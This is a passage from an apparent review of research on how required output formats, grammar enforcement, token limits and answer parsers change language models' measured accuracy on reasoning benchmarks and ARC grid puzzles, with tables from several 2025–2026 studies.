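| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

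Enforcement never lowered a model's average in these comparisons. Some of the largest gains, such as Qwen3.5 9B's rise from 23.1% to 86.7%, probably come from the strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if the model wrapped correct JSON in a code block or reasoned before the JSON. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh but argue that a tester who accepts such answers should also allow them in the grammar. When the models reasoned freely and only the short answer had to be JSON, enforcement added little or nothing for most of them.

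The four-letter requirement added more, up to 17.4 points. In one case, a model's reasoning listed the letters a, a, d and y, but it answered "aaday". With the requirement, it answered "aady". The requirement gives the model a fact about the answer, which is harmless here because the question already implies it. The equivalent for ARC would be a grammar that fixes the size of the output grid, which would make the puzzle easier.

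The researchers also forced models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped on the mathematics tasks, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy by 6.6 points on competition problems. The theorem does not rule out such a drop, because this constraint changes the reasoning itself.

Reasoning models that answer ARC puzzles in an enforced JSON format nearly meet the theorem's conditions, because the constraint starts only after the reasoning has ended. A tester still has to make sure that the grammar accepts everything the parser would accept and keeps the fields in the order the prompt requests. If the prompt asks for the rule first but the software enforces the grid first, the grammar excludes the answer the prompt describes.

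Enforcing a format can't fix the other ways it lowers accuracy. With the format and the four letters both enforced, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Kurt got 77% from the same model on the same task, also with enforced JSON and a reasoning field, but with a solved example in the prompt. The software enforced the format in both tests, so the 75-point gap between Kurt's result and the 2.0% must come from something else, most likely the prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, likewise attribute most of the accuracy loss from required formats to the request in the prompt, not to the decoder.

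## How much a required format costs, and what causes the cost

Several researchers measured the effect of required formats in 2026, mostly on mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles. Any conclusions about abstract grids have to be inferred from their results. There is little direct evidence on grids beyond Land's report that a strict JSON format did worse than a plain prompt on ARC-AGI-2, and Land gave no scores.

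The format cost is a model's accuracy with free-form answers minus its accuracy with a required format on the same items. Published values range from below zero, where the format helped, to 36 points or more.

### The request and its enforcement

Lee and colleagues separated the loss from requesting a format from the loss from enforcing it. They tested ten models. Six were open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which their developers publish for anyone to run. The other four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, are closed models that companies offer only as a service. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles.

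The models answered each problem in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. Every format had one part for the reasoning and one for the answer. Two conditions used the same prompt to request the format, but software enforced it in only one of them. In the main comparison, the models ran with their built-in thinking switched off.

Scoring was lenient about formatting. When a program could not parse a reply, a second program searched the text for the answer, and on the mathematics problems a language model judged whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one. A misplaced bracket therefore had little or no effect on a model's score, so the drops reflect wrong answers.

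All six open-weight models did worse on average with a required format. Together they answered 61.5% of the problems correctly in free text, 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% with an enforced one. Lee and colleagues ran McNemar tests on the 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. The format had a significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it. The other three showed an effect only with enforcement, which is no more than chance would produce in 72 tests at the 5% level. With the fullest prompt, which described the format and gave examples, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6.

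The average loss from enforcement is small, but some losses are large. On the mathematics problems in JSON, the request lowered the six models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 4.3. The smallest model, SmolLM3, lost 11.9 points with the request and 22.8 with enforcement.

When the prompt requested a format, three of the four closed models improved on average. Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and GPT-5.4 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Enforcing XML, however, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59.4 points, because the model often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. With enforced JSON, it did slightly better than in free text. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to write structured output in JSON and that this training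 did not carry over to other formats.

### Answers that change in both directions

Many individual answers changed when the prompt requested a format. About 24% of the answers that the open-weight models had got right in free text became wrong, a loss of about 15 points of accuracy (0.24 × 61.5). The net loss was only about 4 points, so the models must also have gained about 11 points on problems they had missed in free text.

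Many of these changes are probably due to chance. The models sampled their answers with some randomness and answered each problem once per condition, so two free-text runs would also have differed. Lee and colleagues don't report a second free-text run, so the net loss is a better guide to the format's effect than the share of answers that changed.

Answers changed most often when the format altered the length of the reply. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same problem, and the median difference was 162 tokens. The share of right answers that became wrong was lowest when the length hardly changed and exceeded 40% at the largest changes in length. One explanation is that a model writes out less of its working when asked for a fixed format. But a problem that confuses a model could also lead to replies with very different lengths and answers,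 whatever the format.

### Logic puzzles, where some models gained

The ZebraLogic logic puzzles are the closest of these tasks to abstract puzzles. The solver receives clues about several people or objects, deduces which attributes belong to each, and picks an answer from two to six options. The rules are in the text, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples as it does in ARC. The table shows the free-text accuracy and the change, in points, with JSON.

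| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | −6.6 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.1% | −8.3 | −10.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.9% | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 69.3% | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.4% | −6.1 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 43.1% | +8.4 | +6.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.4% | −11.3 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 65.4% | +13.5 | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.8% | +1.5 | +0.4 |
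| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.8% | +4.0 | +7.6 |

Lee and colleagues found that, where the gains were larger, free text had often led the model to work poorly. Olmo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the puzzles in free text with a guess and no reasoning, but in JSON it wrote some reasoning because there was a field for it. When the guesses were excluded, the gains mostly disappeared. Nemotron 3 Nano reasoned first in JSON, but in free text it tended to begin with a table that it filled in before working through the clues, and its early mistakes then spread.

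For each of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers examined 100 puzzles that the model had solved with a required format but not in free text. The free-text failures were mostly real errors of deduction, in which the model settled on the wrong person or object. The researchers concluded that the format helped these models apply the clues more reliably.

These gains seem to come from the reasoning field and not from JSON syntax, so a free-text prompt that made the model reason in the same order might produce them too. The measured effect of a format always depends on the free-text prompt it is compared with. If that prompt lets an ordinary model guess the output grid of an ARC puzzle immediately, a JSON schema with a "rule" field before the grid could look like an improvement.

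### Asking for the same content in prose

A prompt that requests JSON often requests extra content too, such as a restatement of the problem or a check of the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a control prompt to separate the effect of the format from that of the extra content. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required seven sections, including a restatement, a list of known values, a strategy, detailed steps with a check on each, and the final answer. The control prompt, at 1,280 characters, asked for the same content in prose under labelled headings. A third prompt only told the model to think step by step.

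Fan used these prompts to test several models on 100 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Short step-by-step prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36.2 points between the first prompt and the last. The extra content accounts for 8.0 of those points, since the prose prompt also required it, and writing it as JSON accounts for the other 28.2. GPT-4o-mini shows a similar split, and Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. An equivalent XML prompt lowered scores about as much as JSON. On easy school word problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

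Fan attributes the difference to spare capacity. On this view, a model has a limited ability to do several things at once while it writes, and keeping brackets, quotation marks and fields in order uses some of it. A model that finds the problem easy has enough left over, but a model near its limit doesn't. Accuracy alone doesn't show how close a model is to that limit. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with the short prompt, but on the 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

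Results from other tasks loosely fit this account. On 100 puzzles about tracking objects through a series of swaps, GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points with JSON, while the scores of the other three models in the main comparison changed by one point. On graduate-level exam questions, Haiku 4.5 gained 15 points in law, where the JSON prompt told it to analyse every option, and lost 13 in physics, where it had to derive the answer in sequence.

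### Running out of room

Most of Haiku 4.5's loss had a simple cause. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's detailed JSON replies reached the limit. Of those 49 unfinished replies, 45 were wrong. Fan repeated the test with larger limits:

| Prompt | Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short step-by-step | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
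| Detailed JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Detailed JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

When the token limit was raised to 8,192, Haiku 4.5 scored higher in JSON than it had in detailed prose under the original limit. The 28-point gap between prose and JSON was therefore largely due to length, because JSON repeats its field names in every step and needs more tokens for the same content. Fan reports no prose run with the larger limit, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if both formats had it.

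The token limit can't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because none of its JSON replies reached the limit, and raising it to 8,192 tokens moved the score only from 34% to 36%. This is the best evidence that formatting competes with reasoning, but the competition is still inferred from scores, as Fan had no access to the inner workings of these closed models.

Fan also classified 81 problems that Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o solved with the short prompt but failed in JSON. In 20 of Haiku's 35 failures, the model left out part of its reasoning, as expected if the limit cut it short. In 12 of GPT-4o's 21 failures, the model made an arithmetic slip, which fits divided attention better.

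The size of the required JSON object mattered a lot. Fan tried four schemas on the same kind of problem. The smallest required only an answer, the light one added reasoning, and the medium one required an approach, a list of steps and an answer. The heavy one was the 1,774-character version.

| Model | No format | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
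| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The light schema did not measurably reduce these models' performance. GPT-4o's sharp drop to 17.0% with the answer-only schema is a separate problem, because that schema left it no room to reason. The heavy schema differs from the others in length, number of fields and depth of nesting, so the experiment doesn't show which of these hurt performance.

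### Stronger models on harder problems

The evidence that a required format doesn't lower Sonnet 4.6's scores is weaker than the averages suggest. Its original score with the heavy schema was 93%, but two later runs gave 60% and 63%, while its scores with the other prompts stayed stable. Fan blames a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but a drop confined to the heaviest schema is also what we would expect if the format itself lowered scores.

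To test whether stronger models seem unaffected by JSON only because the problems are easy for them, Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 133 problems from AIME, a demanding high-school mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems. Opus solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it, a difference that chance would produce about 9% of the time. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it lost 4.0 points. Neither loss is significant alone. Together they are (p = 0.024), but Fan combined them only as an exploratory step after the main analysis. On 500 extremely hard mathematics problems, of which Opus solved only 28.8%, JSON made almost no difference. Opus solved 41 problems only without it and 40 only with it.

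The evidence that a required format lowers the score of the study's strongest model is weak. With extended thinking on, the gap on the competition problems shrank to 2.3 points.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If formatting competes with reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before it starts formatting. Lee and colleagues tested this with conversion, in which the model answers in free text and a second request puts the answer into the required format. Compared with reasoning and formatting at once, conversion significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points.

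On the logic puzzles, all six open-weight models scored one to five points higher after the second request than in free text. Converting the answers alone can't add correct ones, so the second request must also have given the models another chance to look at the problem, and perhaps to settle on an option where the first reply had not.

Built-in thinking, which also comes before the format applies, raised accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but lowered it in 11. With thinking on, the accuracy lost to the format on the logic puzzles fell to about one point or less for five of the six models, and the sixth scored higher with the format.

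Fan's version of the experiment used a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem in natural language and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku 4.5 scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 89.0% with no required format. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% inside the JSON and 59.6% with no required format. Fan concludes that delaying the format recovers 80% to 87% of the loss caused by reasoning inside the JSON.

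This experiment changed the size of the JSON object as well as its timing. The delayed version asked for only three fields, while the comparison version used the heavy schema with seven sections. Haiku 4.5's performance had not dropped on the medium schema, which is about the same size as the delayed one, even though the model reasoned inside the JSON, so some of the recovery probably came from the smaller object. Lee and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they used the same formats in both conditions.

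At the other extreme, a tester can leave no room for reasoning. Many services offer function calling, in which the model fills in the arguments for a program instead of writing a reply. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer this way, it wrote only the arguments and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text and 51% with the service's plain JSON mode.

### A study that found almost no effect

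Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, concluded that a requested format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They asked for JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks, including school mathematics, last letters, tracking objects and spotting faulty code. The free-text prompt also asked for reasoning and an answer, so that only the format differed. They repeated everything with the model in five roles, such as a detective or a chef, and pooled the results.

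The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at both the 5% and the 10% significance level. A format effect appeared in two combinations at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce about one and two, respectively. One effect was a gain, with YAML raising accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

This is good evidence that required formats don't greatly reduce GPT-4o's accuracy on these tasks, but small reductions could have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o scored at least 94% on three of the eight tasks in free text, so those tasks were probably too easy to show much harm from a format. On another task, which had only 40 questions, JSON raised accuracy from 25.0% to 33.0%, but the difference was not significant and so counted as no effect.

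Required formats did not affect OpenAI's o3, but among several smaller models, 7 of 24 scenarios showed an effect. This agrees with the other experiments, in which weaker models lose more from a required format.

### Studies that blame enforcement

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone. On 1,000 simple generated problems, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 19.7% correctly when the prompt requested JSON. When software enforced a schema with only an answer field, every reply was valid, but accuracy fell to 11.0%.

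Most of this loss depends on how one scores the requested JSON. If only answers in the required form count, accuracy was 12.0% with the request and 11.0% with enforcement. The two-step arithmetic problems show why, since with the request the models answered 32.2% of them correctly but only 3.3% both correctly and in valid form. The schema would have forbidden the other correct replies, perhaps because they included some working.

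Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn a request for a meeting into a JSON object with the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. It produced a valid object every time, with or without software enforcing the schema, but its accuracy was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

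Nguyen and colleagues proved that enforcement can't cause such a loss under certain conditions, so either one of those conditions failed or the software did not work as intended. The order of the fields is one possible cause. The request mentions the duration first, while Ray's schema lists it fourth, after the start time. If the software enforced the schema's order and the model would have chosen another, the grammar ruled out some correct replies. Ray did not test this.

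In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) also reports a large drop in performance when a format was enforced. The test used 200 school word problems, with five runs per condition and built-in thinking switched off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

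Requesting JSON lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered the score by another 25.3. The other two models scored higher with requested JSON than in free text, and their scores fell only slightly when software enforced it. Verma concludes that the loss comes from enforcement and varies by model, the reverse of Lee and colleagues' conclusion.

The theorem limits the possible explanations for Llama's result. If the scorer accepted replies in which Llama worked through the problem before writing the JSON, enforcing the format from the first token would have removed that working. Verma doesn't describe the schema or these replies in the chapter, so this explanation is a guess. A separate test is consistent with the theorem. When Verma enforced a schema on function calls, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for Qwen3 8B, which had often written invalid calls, and did not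 change for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which had not.

### Why the results differ

Comparing the same model across experiments removes much of the disagreement. Haiku 4.5 appears in two of them, on competition mathematics each time:

| Experiment | JSON object | Token limit | Without JSON | With JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Fan | Reasoning and answer | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
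| Fan | Seven sections | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Fan | Seven sections | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |

Performance collapsed only when the long object was combined with the short limit. Fan measured the 88.7% without JSON once, with the shorter limit. The results for GPT-4o also agree. Yuan and colleagues found that a two-field format had almost no effect on it, and Fan's light schema, which also has two fields, did not hurt it even on very hard problems.

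Problem difficulty also partly explains why the effect of a required format varies. Requesting JSON raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 4.2 points on Verma's school problems but lowered it by 9.1 points on the competition problems of Lee and colleagues.

Length limits can also distort the free-text score. In Verma's first run, Qwen3 8B scored 27.2% in free text, although it normally scores about 92% on these problems. Verma had left its thinking mode on, and the long reasoning hit the token limit before the model reached an answer. In another test of the same model on the full set of 1,319 problems, accuracy was 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024.

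The scoring method also affects how much a required format appears to lower scores. When Lee and colleagues replaced their first program for reading mathematical answers with a language model judge, the average drop on those problems shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points. The program had missed correct answers more often in the structured formats than in free text.

After these corrections, small and mid-sized open models still show a modest loss, usually a few points, even with a simple two-field format and enough room to write. The loss is largest on hard problems. The experiments don't settle whether asking for the format or enforcing it generally causes more of the loss, because that depends on whether enforcement stops the model from writing out reasoning it otherwise would.

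### Puzzles at the edge of a model's ability

Testers learn nothing from puzzles that are too easy or too hard for a model, so they often choose ARC puzzles, some of which a model can only just solve. The drop in score caused by a required format also looks larger on such puzzles. Suppose a format cuts a model's odds of solving any puzzle by a third. For a model that would solve 95.8% of puzzles, the odds fall from about 23 to 1 to about 15 to 1. The table applies the same cut to three ARC-AGI-2 scores quoted earlier and to a score of 5%, assuming all the puzzles are equally hard for the model.

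| Score without the format | Score with the format | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95.8% | 93.8% | 2.0 |
| 49.3% | 39.3% | 10.0 |
| 23.5% | 17.0% | 6.5 |
| 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.6 |

The format does the same harm in every row, but the model in the middle loses five times as much as the model at the top. The loss also depends on the mix of puzzles. If a model solved half the puzzles with 99% reliability and the other half with 1%, it would also score 50%, but the same harm would lower its score by less than half a point. The format will therefore lower a model's score far more when the model has about a 50% chance of solving each puzzle than on a full benchmark where it happens to score 50%.

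Fan's capacity explanation makes the stronger prediction that the harm itself grows as a model nears its limit. Fan tested this with a regression on the odds of a correct answer, which accounts for the arithmetic above, and found that JSON reduced the odds more for models that did worse on the other hard tests (p = 0.004). If that holds for grids, both the larger harm and the arithmetic would lower accuracy on puzzles at the edge of a model's ability.

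Grids also make the length problem worse. A 30-by-30 grid takes about 1,800 tokens to write, including separators. Fan's original limit of 2,048 tokens would leave a model fewer than 250 for everything else. A response that also required a copy of the input grid could not fit.

Judging from the mathematics results, requiring a short object with a "rule" field followed by the output grid should reduce a capable model's accuracy only slightly, if the model has enough tokens. A schema that requires a restatement, a list of objects and a record of every step is much riskier, especially for a small model without built-in thinking. None of these experiments included the models that now lead the ARC-AGI tables, and none tested whether a model could find an unstated rule in a grid.

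## Reading and scoring the answer

Before a scoring program can compare an answer with the solution, the parser has to find a grid in the model's reply and check that its rows are of equal length and contain only the digits 0 to 9. The parser can miss or reject a correct answer, and published scores rarely show how often this happens.

### One correct grid in several notations

The answer to the small mirror puzzle is [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 3]]. Suppose the prompt asks for exactly this notation. The table compares a strict parser, which reads the whole reply as JSON, with a tolerant one, which searches for rows of digits anywhere in the reply.

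| Reply | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| The grid as requested | Correct | Correct |
| The grid in a code fence (lines of three backticks before and after it) | Unreadable | Correct |
| The final bracket is missing | Unreadable | Correct |
| The comma between two rows is missing | Unreadable | Correct |
| Three lines of digits, without brackets or commas | Unreadable | Correct |
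| One flat list: [0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 3] | Readable, but not a grid | Depends on the parser |
| The last row is missing: [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3]] | Wrong shape | Wrong shape |

Every reply except the last contains all nine cells in the right order. The strict parser rejects five of those six, and a tester who records only whether each answer is right or wrong would count them as reasoning failures.

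The flat list is the hardest case to judge. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), a test in which models turn pictures of coloured grids into numbers, accepts such a list if it has the expected number of cells, then folds it into rows of the right width. In an ARC puzzle, this would supply part of the solution, because the solver has to choose the size of the output. Nine numbers could form a 3×3 grid, a single row or a single column.

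Exact match gives no credit for near misses, which is a problem when a model solves few puzzles. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) interferes with the internal computations of Google's Gemma-4-26B to study how it processes ARC puzzles. The model normally solves about 23% of the puzzles, but almost none under any kind of interference, so exact match could not show which kind did more harm. The study therefore reports cell-wise accuracy, the share of cells that match the solution, with a score of zero if the grid has the wrong shape.

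Answers that don't follow the puzzle's rule can still score well on cell-wise accuracy. A blank three-by-three grid matches five of the nine cells in the mirror answer, or 56%. In a 20-by-20 "clean up" puzzle with ten stray cells, a model that copied the input unchanged would score 97.5%. The measure can show that one prompt brings a weak model closer to the answers than another, but it gives little evidence of whether the model has found the rule.

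### Rescoring the ConceptARC answers

Beger and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of correct grids lost to formatting. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models, on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles. The models received the puzzles as text and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. Each puzzle went to the model in a fresh request, and the model had one attempt. o3 ran at low and medium effort. The other two had a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, which roughly matches o3's medium setting.

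The required JSON object contained a rule in words and the grid, written inside quotation marks as plain rows of digits. Some replies broke this format by putting brackets around the rows, as in the nested list above, or by separating the rows with commas or slashes. Following ARC Prize's method, the researchers first marked all of these replies wrong. They then checked whether the intended grids were correct.

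The table shows some of the results for puzzles given as text, in per cent.

| Model and setting | Requested format only | Other formats accepted | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 77.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 55.0 | 59.2 | 4.2 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 52.1 | 59.6 | 7.5 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 70.8 | 73.8 | 3.0 |
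| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, with Python | 8.3 | 13.1 | 4.8 |

Claude gained 59 puzzles and moved from 5.8 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead, within half a point of the human score of 73.0%. The people in the comparison drew their grids with an editing tool, so they could not make text-formatting errors. The original parser accepted only 83% of Claude's correct answers (60.2 / 72.5) but all of Gemini's.

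Beger and colleagues conclude that accepting other formats does not greatly affect their overall results. That is fair for their purposes, because the median gain over all 16 text settings was 1.1 points, no image score changed, and their main claims concern the models' rules and the gap between text and images. The effect is large for someone choosing between Claude and Gemini, but the gap between those two models is about two standard errors under either scoring, so neither ranking is certain. The gain of 59 puzzles does not have this uncertainty, because the researchers rescored the same replies.

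Rescoring also changes the measured effect of Python. Under the original scoring, access to Python lowered Claude's score by 5.2 points and GPT-4o's by 6.3. With other formats accepted, the losses were 13.3 points for Claude and 1.5 for GPT-4o, so most of GPT-4o's original loss came from a change in how it wrote its answers.

### When the scorer expects a letter

A prompt and a scorer can each be reasonable but incompatible. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit of small open models, describes such a mismatch in the audit's own software. One of its benchmarks was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, not grid puzzles.

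The step-by-step prompt told the model to reason and then give the letter of the correct answer on the last line. The scorer marked a reply correct only if the reply, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. Most replies opened with a word such as "Let" or "Looking" and ended in a sentence that contained the letter, so the scorer marked them wrong. Accuracy fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, for all five main models.

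The researchers corrected the scores in two ways without asking the models to reason again. First, a program searched the saved replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is". Second, they added the words "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model write one more letter, which software restricted to A, B, C or D. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 questions.

| Model | Average of four other prompts | Step by step, original scorer | Phrase search | One more letter |
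|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Mean | 79.6 | 14.2 | 75.5 | 80.8 |

After the second repair, the step-by-step prompt did about as well as the others on average. Going by the original scores, the prompt would have seemed to leave the models unable to answer science questions.

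Even the phrase search extracted the wrong answer from some of Qwen's replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee capped replies at 256 tokens, and Qwen sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the cap. The search then picked up an early repeated letter instead of the intended answer.

On a multiple-choice test, a score below guessing level suggests that something is wrong with the test. Grid puzzles lack this check because random guessing would score almost zero. If a parser rejected nearly every correct grid from a small model, the resulting score of 5% would look like an ordinary weak result.

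Parsers also work better on some models than on others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, a pattern-matching parser found no answer in 47.4% of replies from the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but in only 2.5% from a Falcon-3 model of the same size. *ABCD* (2026) found that most models used the expected wording in over 95% of their replies on the same exam, while two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70% to 80%. A leaderboard that relied on that wording alone would put the DeepSeek models at a disadvantage regardless of whether their answers were right.

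### Answers that run out of room

If a reply reaches its token limit, the answer can be lost, as happened to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a long JSON format. Grid answers are especially at risk because they come last and get longer as the puzzle grows. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), a set of spatial tasks on grids, 10% of GPT-4o's replies were unreadable or incomplete, and the rate across models rose with grid size.

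Token limits vary widely between tests that people compare. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind published scores on a mathematics competition. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens, but three were limited to 3,000 or 3,072.

A tester can set the limit according to the size of the grid, as *Grid2Matrix* does. This works when the model writes only the grid, but a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens before it starts the grid. The tester can also warn the model. The prompt in *Grid-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict how grids change, tells the model to "reserve enough of the response budget" for the final answer. It also tells the model to keep its reasoning short, which could cause it to fail some hard puzzles.

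Tolerant parsers can hide truncation. If the length limit cuts a model off after row 28 of a 30-by-30 grid, a strict parser reports a missing bracket. A parser that collects rows finds a well-formed 28-row grid and records a wrong shape, as if the model had misjudged the output size. The service that runs the model usually reports whether a reply stopped at the limit, so the tester can count these cases separately.

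### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about answer length concerns planning puzzles. In these, unlike in ARC puzzles, the prompt states the rules, and the difficulty lies in carrying out a long sequence of legal moves. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four planning puzzles. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to almost zero. The researchers concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

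One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
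| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so a complete list for 13 disks would not have fitted even without any reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued, models hit the length limit or stopped before reaching it. In one replication, a model broke off its list with the remark "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for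 firm figures.

An early version of Lawsen's comment assumed that the models must write out the whole move list at every step of their reasoning, which would use up the limit at seven or eight disks. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected the estimate to 12 disks. This weakens the argument, since most models collapsed before nine.

Shojaee and colleagues replied with a revised version of their paper that removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion, because the models also failed on puzzles with much shorter answers. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a short list of legal moves. The models also did no better when the prompt gave them the algorithm, and they failed on river crossings with three pairs,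 which take 11 moves.

Lawsen also noted that small random slips add up in a long answer, as they do when a model copies a large grid, but a constant error rate doesn't explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy over 31 moves, the same error rate would give about 66% accuracy over the 255 moves needed for eight disks (0.95^(255/31)). Its accuracy with eight disks was close to zero, so it made more errors per move on the longer puzzle.

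Other researchers then reran the tests with the length problem removed. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, it succeeded with up to 100 pairs, and the hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks. No reply reached the length limit, but the models still collapsed. They failed even earlier when they made one move at a time and saw the new position after each, often because they went round in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once.

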